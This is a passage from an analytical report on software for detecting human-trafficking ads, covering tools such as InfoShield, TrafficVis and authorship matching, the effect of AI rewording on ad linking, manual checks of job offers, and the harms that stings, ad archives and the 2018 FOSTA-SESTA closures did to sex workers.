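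Of the possible responses to a flag, a police visit is the hardest to undo. News.at's *Dutzende Festnahmen wegen Menschenhandels bei Europol-Aktion* (2026) reports that authorities from 34 countries carried out 137,810 checks in one week in September 2026, in trades such as farming, nail studios and massage salons. They found 248 victims or potential victims, about one per 556 checks. A list that is 9% right has a far higher hit rate, but many of these were checks on documents or vehicles, which take an honest person a few minutes. The officers also arrested 27 suspected traffickers and made 86 arrests for other offences, such as illegal employment or prostitution. Somebody whom police visit because of a wrong flag could therefore be arrested for something else, a risk that sex workers know well. Visits that start from ads may not find many victims either. The National Institute of Justice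 notes that US stings based on escort ads typically uncovered few victims for the number of ads searched, and that some agencies have stopped running them.

### What a missed lure costs

The same week of checks shows what a missed lure can lead to. In Romania, recruiters had promised fair pay to vulnerable people, some of them minors, who then had to work more than twelve hours a day on farms without pay. On a livestock farm in Cyprus, officers found a man who had to work ten hours a day with no days off, which came to about 300 unpaid hours a month. Checking all 10,400 flags in the example would take 1,040 hours, so counting only working time, the review would be worthwhile if it spared one person three and a half months on such a farm.

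Most lures that get past a classifier will not cause that much harm, because many readers ignore them or notice something is wrong. Removing a lure may not prevent the harm if the recruiter posts another one the same afternoon, and it does nothing for people who have already replied. A message advising them to check the employer before they travel could prevent more harm than removing the ad, and if the flag was wrong, the employer would lose a few nervous applicants.

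## What can be found by linking ads and checking employers?

Linking ads can show that one person or business is behind many of them, and checking an employer can show that a job offer is false. Neither proves trafficking. Using a generative model to write ads weakens links based on wording, but it doesn't change the phone number in an ad or add a fake employer to a company register.

### Why judge a group instead of a single ad?

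Developers turned to groups of ads because a trafficker often writes ads for several people at once. *DeltaShield* (Vajiac, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the average pimp controls four to six victims and that 56% of victims have no say in what their ads contain. If one person writes the ads for five victims, the ads will probably resemble each other, even if none of them looks suspicious alone.

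Labels on single ads had also proved unreliable. Vajiac and colleagues looked for exact copies in Trafficking-10k, which experts had labelled one ad at a time. Copies made up 12% of the collection, and 40% of them had conflicting labels. Some copies may have had different photos, which could explain part of the disagreement.

*An Entity Resolution approach to isolate instances of Human Trafficking online* (2015) describes an early system that linked ads into groups and then judged each group by its size, its spread over time and place, and how closely its ads were connected. It considered only groups of more than 300 ads. A trafficker with five victims would have had to post an average of over 60 ads for each to be included, but a busy escort agency would have easily passed the threshold.

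### How InfoShield groups ads

InfoShield is a program that groups ads by their wording, without any labelled examples. Lee, Vajiac and colleagues (2021), in *INFOSHIELD*, presented it first, and the 2023 paper describes it in more detail and adds a version that can take in new ads as they arrive. The team came from Carnegie Mellon University, McGill University and Marinus Analytics. The program works in two stages, a rough one (steps 1 and 2) and a fine one (steps 3 and 4):

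1. It scores every phrase of up to five words. A phrase scores high if it is prominent in one ad but rare in the rest of the collection, so a common greeting scores low.
2. It keeps the highest-scoring phrases of each ad and joins any two ads that share one. Chains of joined ads form a rough group, which may include ads that do not belong together.
3. Within each rough group, it lines up similar ads word by word and looks for a template, the text they have in common. The template has slots for the parts that change, such as a name or the opening hours.
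4. It keeps the template only if this makes the whole collection shorter to write down. Otherwise it treats the ads as unrelated.

Step 4 applies the minimum description length principle. The program calculates the total number of bits, *C* = *C*(*M*) + *C*(*D*|*M*), where *C*(*M*) is the number of bits needed to write down the templates and *C*(*D*|*M*) is the number needed to write down the slot contents and any corrections for each ad once its template is known.

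Suppose the vocabulary has 65,536 words, so each word takes 16 bits. Five 50-word ads that differ only in one name take 5 × 50 × 16 = 4,000 bits if the program writes them out in full. A template takes about 810 bits, and each ad then needs about 80 more for its name and some bookkeeping. The total is about 1,200 bits, so the program keeps the template. If the ads shared only one phrase, the corrections would take more bits than the template saved, and the program would not group the ads.

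The method uses a cost function to determine how similar two ads must be, so nobody has to set a threshold in advance. It uses no language-specific rules, and the team ran it on English, Spanish, Italian and Japanese tweets. An officer can read one template for a group of ads, with the changing parts highlighted, which takes less time than reading every ad.

### What the 85% precision means

InfoShield treats every ad that fits a template as suspicious. On Trafficking-10k, 84.8% of the ads it flagged had a trafficking label from experts, and it found 50.7% of all the ads with that label. The paper's figures imply that it flagged about 2,010 ads, and that the experts had labelled about 305 of them (15%) harmless or unsure.

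The labels may be wrong for some of those 305 and for some of the 1,700 flags that count as correct. Vajiac, Chau and colleagues report in *TRAFFICVIS* that ads containing the word "Asian" were significantly more likely to be labelled as trafficking, whether or not they involved it. Massage parlours often use that word, and if they also reuse their texts, InfoShield's flags would match the labels for a reason unrelated to force or fraud.

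Even so, the program did better than chance. About a third of the ads had a trafficking label, so flagging ads at random would have given a precision of about 33%. The program also had higher precision than Tong and colleagues' network, which reached 71% on the same collection, though the program missed more trafficking ads. Unlike the network, it needed no training on the labels.

If 5.5% of ads involve trafficking, as in the 2015 estimate, and the program flagged the same shares of trafficking and harmless ads as in the test, about 40% of the ads it flagged would involve trafficking. This estimate is rough because Trafficking-10k is a random sample from a much larger collection and lacks the near-copies of most ads. In the full collection, the program would find more groups of both trafficking ads and harmless ads.

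InfoShield scored much higher in a second test, on 157,258 ads supplied by Marinus Analytics, which had labelled 50,985 of them as trafficking. It found 99.8% of the trafficking ads with a precision of 85.4%, which means it wrongly flagged at least 8,600 others. The only labelled groups the researchers describe are six groups of spam and the ads of 96 massage parlours. If the trafficking labels come from those parlours, the test shows that massage parlours reuse their wording. The researchers do not explain how anyone established that the parlours were trafficking people.

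Scripts generate the spam ads, which do not advertise a real person, and nobody knows what they are for. They are among the most repetitive ads on escort sites, so a program that looks for repetition is bound to find them. The team noticed that most spam groups were larger and more uniform than the trafficking groups, which might help to separate the two.

### Joining the groups: TrafficVis

Traffickers may change their text over time or use different texts in different regions, so one trafficker's ads can end up in several InfoShield groups. TrafficVis joins two groups if any of their ads share a phone number, an email address, an image or a social media account. It then ranks the joined groups by the score (log *N* + log *M*) / *r*, where *N* is the number of ads, *M* is the number of text groups and *r* is the groups' average compressed length as a share of their original length. Large,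 repetitive joined groups therefore come first. An investigator sees each joined group on a single screen, with a map, a timeline and the templates.

Four experts tried it on ten groups of linked ads. By their average ratings, the most likely explanation was ordinary, voluntary sex work for six groups, trafficking for three and a massage parlour for one. Two of the ten were close calls. The researchers had picked the groups by hand to be varied, so three in ten is not an estimate of how often linked ads involve trafficking. But the ads in every group resembled each other or shared a contact detail or image, and the experts still did not rate trafficking the most likely explanation for most groups.

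The experts took 2 minutes and 36 seconds per group on average. One estimated that the same job would take 20 to 30 minutes with Traffic Jam, the search tool that Marinus sells. Three of the four experts either worked at Marinus, which supplied the ads, or had co-written the paper, so their praise for the program is weaker evidence than their labels.

The experts based their labels on familiar signs, citing ethnicity, phrases such as "new in town", several women in one ad, and risky services. The study of closed cases supported ethnicity as a sign, but not travel phrases or several women in one ad. TrafficVis can help show which ads belong together, but the expert still has to judge what the group is. Nobody compared the ten answers with the results of an investigation. The tool lets an expert label hundreds or thousands of ads at once, so one misjudgement can mislabel all of them.

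*Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (2025) describes a system that treats each InfoShield group as a point in a network and records how many ads, phone numbers and locations it has. The system then labels the points whose features people think are typical of trafficking, so its labels can be no more accurate than those beliefs.

### Matching the writer

Many ads have no phone number to link them by. In *IDTraffickers*, Saxena, Van Dijck and colleagues (2023) found phone numbers in 202,439 of 513,705 Backpage ads from December 2015 to April 2016. They report this as 37%, but it is 39%. They also point out that programs that look for near-copies miss paraphrased ads. Their alternative is authorship attribution, recognising a writer by habits such as punctuation, spacing and emoji use.

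They joined ads that shared phone numbers and treated each group as one seller. After dropping sellers with fewer than five ads, they had 87,595 ads from 5,244 sellers. They hid the phone numbers, trained a language model to predict the seller from the text, and used the model to find the ads most similar to a given one. If the seller had 20 other ads in the collection, for example, they looked at the 20 closest matches. On average, 88.5% of the matches came from the right seller, compared with 16% before the model was trained on escort ads.

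That strong result may not come entirely from writing style. The team tried to hide names and places too, but gave up because the software for finding them made too many mistakes. The model could have matched some ads by the woman's name or the neighbourhood. It also did worse for sellers with few ads, and the test excluded sellers with fewer than five, who probably include many women who work alone.

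Because the labels are based on phone numbers, a seller with two phones may count as two people. In one case the team examined, the model confused two sellers who both typed long rows of question marks and mentioned Japanese services. The researchers suspect that some such pairs are the same seller but cannot confirm it. Two businesses might also have copied each other. Saxena and colleagues urge police not to rely on a match alone as evidence for a prosecution.

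Photos help a little in linking ads, because they can show the same room, pose or clothes in several ads. *MATCHED* (Saxena, Bashpole and colleagues, 2025) used 27,619 ad texts and 55,115 photos from seven American cities. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (Saxena, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, reports that adding photos improved the search results by about 5% compared with text alone, and that text remained more useful than photos.

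### Who else shares a phone number?

Escort agencies, massage parlours and independent women who work together also share phones, photos and wording. Hundman and colleagues had already noted that escorts produce clusters of similar ads. The ads of two friends who share a phone therefore look much like those of two women controlled by one man.

Some links do not even show cooperation, because copied photos and reassigned phone numbers can connect strangers. Vajiac and colleagues nonetheless treat a shared phone number or an identical image as a firm connection, since two unrelated groups are very unlikely to have either in common. A single wrong link is enough to merge two groups, and larger groups are more likely to contain one. If 1% of links are wrong, a group that depends on 100 links has a 63% chance of containing at least one wrong link. Investigators should therefore check the links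 that hold a large network together before treating it as one organisation.

A shared phone number can be more informative in job ads than in ads for sexual services. Several women might share a number for many reasons, most of them legal in themselves or at least voluntary. One number for jobs at a hotel, a farm and a security firm is odd unless it belongs to a recruitment agency, which can be checked. Staff at the African anti-trafficking organisation described in *Investigating Human Trafficking Recruitment Online* often see such repetition. "These people use the same name for everything," its project manager told the researchers, adding that they might also use one phone number for WhatsApp. Suspected traffickers there tend to change an old post slightly and publish it again, often from the same account.

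The study recommends that social media platforms look for accounts that post the same suspicious job repeatedly and for different accounts that give the same contact details or locations. Honest agencies also repeat job posts and share contact details or locations across accounts, so a platform would need a way to recognise them.

### What rewording breaks

InfoShield cannot connect ads that have no distinctive phrase in common, and a generative model can easily produce such ads. The first stage would not group them, so the second stage would never process them together. Near-copies may still turn up where recruiters are careless or paste the same text into several groups, but a lack of near-copying between two ads would no longer suggest that they have different authors.

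Authorship matching is better suited to paraphrase, because people who reword their own ads keep many of their writing habits. When a model does the rewording, some of the habits in the text come from the model. Saxena's thesis lists AI-generated text among the factors that affect how well the method would work beyond the old Backpage ads. The method could miss the link between two ads by the same recruiter, or it could attribute ads by an honest café owner and a trafficker to one person because both used the same chatbot. The second error is more serious in a police file, because it would tie an innocent employer to a criminal network.

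Nobody seems to have published a test of how far AI rewording breaks links between trafficking ads. Researchers could run one fairly easily with the IDTraffickers collection by having a model reword the ads, keeping the phone-number labels and repeating the search.

The closest evidence concerns other kinds of fraud. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) analyses scam messages sent to mobile phones, using data from Reddit. The researchers could not tell which messages a model had written, and they conclude that any defence based on text is limited when the text is easy to generate and hard to recognise. They also cite evidence that a single technology company in the Philippines provided web domains to hundreds of thousands of scam platforms, so messages with no wording in common can still lead to the same supplier.

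*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) tests how well language models classify emails with and without evidence beyond the text. Language models rewrote real emails into 23,100 variants, and other models sorted these into phishing, spam and valid mail. The sorting models saw either the text alone or the text with its links, sender and attachments. A similar collection of job ads, with accounts and contact details attached, would show how much a job site misses by reading only the text. The test would also have to link ads to one another, whereas the email test sorts each message separately.

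Rewording leaves several kinds of link in place:

| Link between ads | After AI rewording | Who can see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Mostly lost | Anyone | A common template, or the same chatbot |
| Phone number or messaging name | Unchanged | Anyone, if the ad gives one | An agency, a shared office or a reassigned number |
| Account that posts the ads | Unchanged | The site, and partly its users | An agency with many clients |
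| Web domain | Unchanged | Anyone, though the buyer may be hidden | A web company that serves many customers |
| Payment route | Unchanged | Banks and payment firms | An agent who collects fees for several employers |
| Claimed employer | Unchanged | Anyone | A large company with many vacancies |

A recruiter can change these details too, but replacing them takes more effort than generating new text, and applicants need a working way to reply. Investigators have difficulty because different organisations hold different pieces of the evidence. A job site has a record of which account posted an ad and a bank has a record of where the applicant's fee went, but neither has both records.

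### Checking an offer by hand

The African organisation's staff do not stop at links. One of the researchers watched them at work for eight days, four hours a day, and described how they check an ad that looks suspicious. The procedure varies from case to case, but it usually includes these steps:

| Check | What the staff do | Could a program do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Look it up in a public online register and compare its details with the ad; sometimes call the company | Yes, apart from the call, if the register is online |
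| Phone number | Use an app that shows the name linked to the number and whether it is known for spam | Yes, if the app's owner allows it |
| Pay and benefits | Compare the offer with what the job normally pays in that country | Yes, with up-to-date wages for each trade and region |
| Call to the recruiter | Pose as an applicant and listen for lies or exaggeration | Only in part |
| Call to an applicant | Ask what else the recruiter has told them, such as the time and place of an interview | Only in part |
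| Review | Two senior staff judge the case separately, and a third decides if they disagree | No, though a program can check that the file is complete |

If the company does not exist or has closed, the staff look further. If it does exist, they compare its address and contact details with those in the ad. Finding the name in the register is not enough, because suspected traffickers often use the name of a well-known firm. A generative model can write a persuasive company website, but that does not change the address in the register.

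During the call, the staff ask questions that an honest employer should find awkward, such as whether it matters that the applicant has no right to work in the country. Every suspected trafficker they called during the researcher's visit said it would be no problem. That answer is a good reason to warn an applicant, but it is weaker evidence of trafficking, since some employers who hire people without papers pay them as agreed.

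If the suspicions hold up, the staff phone the applicant, explain their concerns and advise against the job, but leave the decision to the applicant. After the call, they write up the case for the two senior reviewers, who decide whether it shows "sufficient evidence of human trafficking" or only a high risk. Most disagreements are about which category fits.

The order makes sense because a mistaken warning may lose an applicant a job, while a mistaken entry in the files may count against a recruiter in later investigations. Staff flag new ads that resemble a confirmed case, so wrongly confirming one case can make later honest ads look suspicious. The organisation also cannot learn much from its successes, because if an applicant stays at home, nobody finds out what would have happened had they gone. "Confirmed" here means that the reviewers agreed, so a record of such cases would not give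 a classifier known outcomes as ground truth.

### What programs could take over

The organisation does almost all of this by hand, with few resources, and many suspicious posts go unexamined. Some posts in the groups attract more than 200 comments within minutes, so dozens of people may have left their phone numbers before anyone looks up the company. A program could check the register, the phone number and the usual pay within seconds of an ad appearing. The study proposes such a tool, along with a form for job seekers to request checks, which they currently do by contacting staff through a messaging app.

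Linking ads would reduce the work further. In the earlier example, checking 10,400 flagged ads took 1,040 hours. If those ads belonged to groups of ten on average, and one check settled a whole group, the work would fall to 104 hours. The saving depends on the groups being correct, because an honest employer whose ad was put in the wrong group would receive that group's verdict.

The calls to recruiters and applicants are harder to automate. A voice model could probably hold the conversation, but staff learn from hesitations and odd answers, and the recruiter might be using a model to answer too. An applicant who has been out of work for a year may also need to hear from a person why the job looks fake. Both calls involve personal data, and the study warns that a tool that stores job seekers' phone numbers could expose them to harm.

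The other obstacle is access, as the owners of phone-number apps and other databases are often unwilling to share data or connect their systems. The study suggests that organisations could build their own database of companies but, for privacy reasons, not of phone numbers.

A company lookup also works only if a register exists and covers the employer. For a job abroad, the relevant register is in the destination country, perhaps in a language that neither the applicant nor the local staff can read. If a government licenses recruitment agencies and publishes the list, a program can check an agent's claim against it. Without such a list, it may be impossible to tell an unlicensed agent from an honest one.

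Many offers never reach this stage. The study covered only ads that named a company and gave contact details, and the staff take a case only if they have phone numbers for both the recruiter and at least one applicant. Recruiters in the same groups also read job seekers' posts and message them privately, which leaves no ad to link or check.

Housekeeping and other domestic jobs are among those that these groups advertise most often, and some of the ads come from private households, which do not appear in a company register. The staff can still compare the wage with the usual rate and check whose name goes with the phone number, but they would have to call to learn anything about the family.

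## How did detection and ad-site closures harm sex workers?

Police who searched escort ads for traffickers also arrested sex workers, and many sex workers lost clients and income after the main American ad sites closed in 2018. Whether the closures led to more violence is less certain. Researchers know least about the effects of storing millions of ads with their phone numbers and photos. Screening job ads exposes other people to some of the same risks, but someone who misses out on work because a site removed an honest ad may never find out.

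### Arrests that began with an ad

An anti-trafficking task force called SAATURN began work in Tucson, Arizona, in October 2015 with a $1.5 million grant. In about three years, officers investigated roughly 100 women, according to the local paper Tucson Weekly. Undercover police contacted women through their online ads, some of which were years old, and arranged to meet them at motels. The project led to 52 misdemeanour arrests for prostitution or escorting without a licence, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine critical of such operations.

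In Hillsborough County, Florida, the sheriff announced 104 arrests after a six-month operation against traffickers. The news site The Appeal reported that, by the sheriff's own data, 28 of those arrested were sex workers. Another of his operations led to 125 arrests, nearly all of them of men, and his office said it had rescued four women and a teenager from trafficking. *Why Human Trafficking Raids Put Sex Workers At Risk*, published by Human Trafficking Search, reports that the Garrison Project, which focuses on policing and mass imprisonment, reviewed all the charging documents and found that prosecutors had charged none of the 125 with trafficking.

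The lack of trafficking charges does not prove that no trafficking occurred, because prosecutors often settle for a lesser charge. But it does mean that an arrest total is not a reliable count of traffickers. The Los Angeles police described 333 people arrested in one operation as "exploiters" and did not say why they arrested 214 others. Brown, a columnist at Reason, suspects that some of the 214 were women arrested for prostitution, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

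Police defend these operations by pointing to the people they find. In one operation across 14 states, officers posted decoy ads and arrested at least 372 buyers of sex, according to the Cook County Sheriff's Office. They also found 35 people, eight of them minors, and offered them services, while 23 people faced trafficking-related charges. Developers make a similar case. INFORMS's *New Analytics Tools Detect and Disrupt Sex Trafficking Activities* (2023) reports that researchers whose program groups sex ads by text and images assisted in operations that led to more than 100 arrests in western Alabama. Finding eight children is a strong argument for such operations, but it does not require arresting any sex workers. The 14-state operation used decoy ads to attract buyers, whereas the Tucson officers answered the women's own ads.

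These cases show that police arrested sex workers in operations they described as anti-trafficking work, and that ads sometimes led them there. We can only infer how much detection software contributed. Officers can find ads by browsing, and they could have run the Tucson stings, as described, without software. Arrests also did not rise nationally as the software spread. *The illegal market for sex in the United States* (Shah, 2026), a review of economic research, reports that the US arrest rate for prostitution fell from 50 per 100,000 people in 1985 to under 5 in 2022, although the rate for Black sex workers remained about four times higher. Software could still make each sting easier to set up, because it brings together ads, phone numbers and places that an officer would otherwise have to look for.

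An arrest can harm sex workers even without a trafficking charge. In some states a first prostitution offence can bring a jail sentence or a fine of up to 10,000 dollars. Shah notes that migrants working in illicit massage parlours may have overstayed tourist visas, so a police visit could lead to their deportation. Nobody seems to have counted how many deportations began with an ad.

### What the signs meant to sex workers

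Police sometimes misread ads because they had not asked the people who write them. The US study of closed cases, described earlier, held discussions with sex workers who had not been trafficked. In the guide for police, Lugo-Graulich and Meyer set the usual reading of several signs beside the sex workers' explanation:

| In the ad | How investigators read it | How sex workers explained it |
|---|---|---|
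| "Text only", "no blocked calls" | A trafficker is screening clients for a victim | A woman who sets her own terms screens clients to stay safe |
| Only receives clients, or only visits them | Somebody restricts her movements | She chooses the place to keep control of the meeting |
| Several women in one ad | A trafficker is selling a group | Friends travel or work together for safety |
| "In town for the weekend" | A trafficker is moving a victim around | Independent workers travel too, and a short stay brings in business |
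| Refuses clients of some ethnicities | A warning to other pimps | Her own preference |

In the closed cases, none of these signs made trafficking more likely once the researchers controlled for the others. The survivors they consulted had expected some of the signs to matter and were surprised by the result for meeting places. A Canadian study, *The changing meaning of “no” in Canadian sex work*, also describes restrictions in ads, such as who may make contact and how, as one way sex workers keep themselves safe.

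A program that counts these phrases as signs of trafficking therefore tends to flag careful women. If they learn this and drop the phrases, they lose a way of turning away dangerous clients before a meeting. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

The sex workers also suggested other signs. They would worry about three or more people who travel in a large group, do not seem to know the usual circuit, move on every three or four days, or have no transport of their own. They would also be wary of prices below the local average. The sample was too small to confirm these signs, and Lugo-Graulich and Meyer recommend testing them on more data. An officer would need to know the local market to use them.

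The people consulted also objected to treating a person's status as fixed, because someone may work under a trafficker's control at some times and independently at others. In a survey described below, 10 of the 98 sex workers who answered online had been trafficked by their own definition, but other people had at some point identified 20 as victims. In a smaller group who mostly worked on the street, 8 said they had been trafficked, and others had identified 5 as victims. Those identified by others may not be the same people who said they had been trafficked, but the counts suggest that outsiders can overestimate trafficking in one setting and underestimate it in another.

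### Archives of ads and faces

Much of the research described so far depends on copies of ads and photos that sex workers never agreed to share. Companies also keep such data. Marinus Analytics, for example, gave economists daily counts of ads from 14 sites.

An archive of ads can help investigators match a missing girl's photo to an ad that a site has since deleted, or see from several years of ads how long somebody has controlled her. But it also holds everyone else's ads, and those people cannot withdraw them. A woman who advertised for six months in 2016 may now be a nurse, with her phone number, face and prices still in a database that police and companies can search. In Tucson, police used ads from years earlier to find women, whatever those women were doing by then.

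Phone numbers from ads also let anti-trafficking projects send unsolicited text messages to people in the sex industry. *Ethics and Efficacy of Unsolicited Anti-Trafficking SMS Outreach* (2022) examines this practice and notes that no earlier research had looked at how technology for offering such help at scale affects the people involved. A message offering a way out might reach a victim at the right moment, but it could also alarm a woman whose family does not know about her work, or a victim whose trafficker reads her messages.

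Evidence of broader effects comes mostly from sex workers' accounts of how they protect themselves. Of the 98 respondents to the online survey, 41% kept a separate phone for work and 91% used digital security, most often encrypted email. They were hiding from violent clients as well as the police, so the figures do not measure fear of archives. Many also distrusted Eros, an ad site that asked for more identity documents, because they believed it passed the documents to the authorities. This belief spread after a raid on one of Eros's call centres, and the survey does not establish whether it was true.

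No study seems to have followed sex workers whose ads are in these databases to see who lost a job, a home or custody of a child as a result. The databases and the use of old ads in stings are documented, but most of the other harm from storing the ads is a reasonable inference.

### Backpage and FOSTA-SESTA

Until 2018, American websites ran little legal risk from their users' ads because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a law from 1996, shielded them from liability for what users posted. Backpage had become the dominant site for sex ads, with annual revenue of 135 million dollars by 2015. The market changed within three weeks:

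- On 21 March 2018, Congress passed FOSTA-SESTA. FOSTA stands for the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, while SESTA stands for the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act.
- On 23 March, Craigslist removed its American personal ads, most of which offered sex for money.
- On 6 April, the Justice Department seized Backpage.
- On 11 April, the president signed the law.

Prosecutors used older charges to seize Backpage five days before the law took effect, though people often blame the law for the site's closure, as Shah's review does. Craigslist, by contrast, closed its section in anticipation of the law.

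The law also makes it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, even when no one is trafficked. The maximum sentence rises to 25 years in prison if the operator promotes or facilitates the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards that the site contributes to trafficking. A site whose advertisers were all consenting adults was therefore still at risk and had reason to close.

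The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the law's use in *Sex Trafficking* (2021). It found that federal prosecutors had brought at least 11 criminal cases against operators of such sites from 2014 to 2020, mostly under racketeering and money-laundering laws. By March 2021 they had used FOSTA's more serious offence in one case. No court had ordered payments to victims under it. One person had sued for damages, and the court had dismissed the case.

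The closures also made police work harder. Many operators moved their sites abroad, and sellers spread across many sites and social media. According to a 2019 FBI document, the agency became significantly less able to find trafficking victims and perpetrators after the seizure of Backpage. Officers knew Backpage well, and it generally answered legal requests, while requests to foreign governments for evidence can take months or years.

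### Clients and income

The best-known survey of the effects, *Erased*, is by sex workers themselves. Blunt and Wolf wrote it for Hacking//Hustling, a collective of sex workers and allies. About a year and a half after the closures, 98 people answered an online survey shared through a New York coalition and on Twitter, and 38 others gave interviews through an organisation for mostly street-based sex workers in Massachusetts.

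In the online group, 72.5% said their finances had become less stable, 81% had difficulty advertising, and 24% said their housing had changed. About 40% had found more than half of their clients through Backpage, where some ads were free. Almost 46% could not afford to advertise on sites that charged. One respondent wrote, "My income decreased by 58% in the year following FOSTA-SESTA."

Only 19% of the street-based group reported greater instability. Few people in that group had advertised online, and most did not know what the law was. The difference between the two groups is some of the better evidence that the closures mattered, because a general downturn should have affected both. But the groups also differ in many other ways, and nobody in the street-based group described themselves as financially secure to begin with.

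The survey's sample was not random, because nobody can sample this group at random. People angry about the law may have been more likely to answer, and some respondents lived outside the United States. But the survey was online, so it could not reach anyone who had lost internet access and may have missed some of the worst losses.

*Deplatforming puts sex workers at risk, study says* (2024), from the City University of New York's public health school (CUNY SPH), summarises the results of a larger survey on deplatforming, in which a website closes a person's account. The researchers worked with sex-worker organisations in several states and offered 20 dollars for each completed survey, which attracted fraud. They received 2,850 replies in the first round alone and ended up with 440 that they trusted.

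Sex workers lost accounts most often on social media, where 32% of those surveyed had lost one, according to the Woodhull Freedom Foundation (2025), an American group that campaigns for sexual freedom. Reason (2024) reports that, of the 270 who answered a question about the effects, 64.1% had lost clients and more than a third had become anxious about what they did online. Many did legal work, such as making pornography or dancing in strip clubs. Disabled, non-white and gender-nonconforming workers were more likely to lose income or feel less safe. The survey shows how much accounts matter to people who depend on them, but not how many closures the 2018 law caused, since many sites already banned sexual content.

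### Did violence increase?

There are strong reasons to expect that the closures led to more violence. A sex worker who finds clients online has time to check them, ask other women for references and agree terms, while on the street she may have only minutes. In an English survey that Shah cites, 44% of outdoor workers had experienced violence from a client, compared with 18% of indoor workers. VerifyHim, a site for checking clients, disappeared after the closures. In Blunt and Wolf's survey, 21% of the online group said they could no longer reach safety information they had used.

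The report's figures do not establish whether violence increased. Its text gives 33.8% as the share who reported an increase in violence from clients, and Shah repeats this. But in the table, 33.8% is the share who had experienced any violence after April 2018, compared with 36% before. Elsewhere, the report gives 36% as the share facing increased violence. The table does not show a decrease either, because "before" covers a person's whole earlier life and "after" covers less than two years. Nearly equal shares over such different periods could well mean that the rate of violence rose.

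The best study with a comparison group found no clear change. Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, compared up to 153 American cities in 2017 and 2018. They reasoned that if the closures had an effect, it should be larger in cities that had used Backpage and Craigslist more. They first tested the method on a change they could already see, the growth of other ad sites, and it worked. By the seventh month, every ad lost on the closed sites had led to 0.73 new ads elsewhere, and over three quarters of the increase went to sites outside the United States. Then they applied it to crime statistics:

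| Outcome | Best estimate of the closures' effect | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trafficking cases | 2.5% fewer | 25% fewer to 41% more |
| Arrests for prostitution | 5.7% more | 1% fewer to 13% more |
| Murders of women | 1.6% fewer | 19% fewer to 26% more |
| Reported rapes | 2.0% more | 3% fewer to 8% more |

The ranges in the last column, which follow from the study's standard errors, are wide. Zeng and colleagues call their results precisely estimated, which is fair for rape but not for murder. They cite earlier research that found the arrival of Craigslist's sex ads reduced murders of women by 10 to 17%, a finding that opponents of the sites dispute. A follow-up study, *Negotiated Safety?*, also links Backpage to fewer murders of women. If the closures had exactly reversed the Craigslist effect, murders of women would have risen by 11 to 20%, which the data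 cannot rule out.

Because the method compares cities, it also cannot detect changes that were the same everywhere, such as any fear the new law caused among all sex workers. The crime figures cover all women, not just sex workers, and many sex workers do not report rape because they fear arrest.

The number of ads recovered even though many women reported losing money, possibly because the women posting ads were not the same ones who had lost money. Women with savings could pay for ads on new sites, unlike those who relied on free ads. Part of the recovery may also be spam, which ad counts include. Specialists told GAO that spam and scams increased on the remaining sites after Backpage closed.

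The evidence that sex workers lost income and safety tools is fairly good, though it rests on their own reports. An increase in violence is plausible but unproven, and the studies are too weak to rule it out.

### The case for closing the sites

Supporters of the closures had serious complaints about Backpage. In 2017, a US Senate investigation found that the site had knowingly carried ads for trafficked people, including ads that used words such as "lolita" and "amber alert". Reports of suspected child sex trafficking to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose 846% between 2010 and 2014, and three quarters of the reports came from Backpage ads. These were not confirmed cases, and the largest site would be expected to produce the most reports. Even so, a government that knew a business profited from ads for children could not be expected to leave it alone.

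Supporters also expected the law to help police pursue such websites, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021). Section 230 had protected the companies that earned money from the ads, but the law let state prosecutors bring cases and survivors sue. Some studies find more trafficking in countries where prostitution is legal, which would be a reason to want a smaller market. Shah notes that others find the opposite, and that critics have faulted much of this research for unreliable data.

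Critics reply that prosecutors already had what they needed, since they seized Backpage without the new law. In Filter's *Federal Watchdog*, Kate D'Adamo of Hacking//Hustling said the law had done no good, as everyone had predicted. Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official behind the review, answered that it might be premature to call the law useless after only three years. Three years is a short time for a criminal law, but the sites were already moving abroad by then, which undermines the argument that the law would make them easier to police.

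Zeng and colleagues suggest that internet providers could block many sites at once, including foreign ones. Blocking has shifted some people from pirated films to legal ones, but they concede that there is no evidence on how it affects trafficking. Blocking would also cut sex workers off from the sites they moved to after 2018.

The harm to sex workers came from closing whole sites, not from removing traffickers' ads, which also strengthens the supporters' case. A site that could tell traffickers' ads from sex workers' ads would have had less reason to close. But the legal risk was large and the sorting unreliable, and Craigslist chose to remove the section. Brookings, an American research institute, describes FOSTA as a cautionary tale for anyone who wants to make platforms liable for what their users post.

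### Who is in the same position when sites police job ads?

Like the careful woman who writes "text only" in an escort ad, some people who use job ads have ordinary ways of hiring or looking for work that resemble a trafficker's. The last column lists what they could lose. These losses are inferred from the escort-ad cases and from how these jobs work, not from measured harm.

| Who | Why the ad may look suspicious | What a mistake could cost |
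|---|---|---|
| Migrant job-seekers | The jobs they need come with visas, housing and transport | A real job abroad |
| Small and informal employers | A mobile number, no website, no entry in a register | Applicants, or a police visit that turns up an unrelated offence |
| Recruiters writing in a second language | Mistakes, or text that a chatbot has polished | The ad, and after repeated flags the account |
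| Massage and hospitality workers | The trade itself, or a request for women | Work, and for some a check on their immigration status |
| Families hiring domestic workers | No company, and a job that comes with a room | A carer, whose wage is lost as well |

Nobody appears to have published a case in which removing job posts demonstrably hurt migrants, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A sex worker knows the same day that her ad has disappeared, and organisations such as Hacking//Hustling can ask her about it, whereas a job-seeker in Kathmandu doesn't know about a farm job if a classifier removed the post before she opened the page. The employer knows the post was removed, but may hire through personal contacts instead.

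Losing a job ad is usually less serious for the person who posted it than losing an escort ad. Offering a job is legal, so an employer can appeal without admitting to a crime, and a hotel that needs cleaners can often advertise elsewhere. Job applicants, whom the program was meant to protect, are also better off in one respect, because police who visit an employer by mistake do not arrest them for reading the ad.

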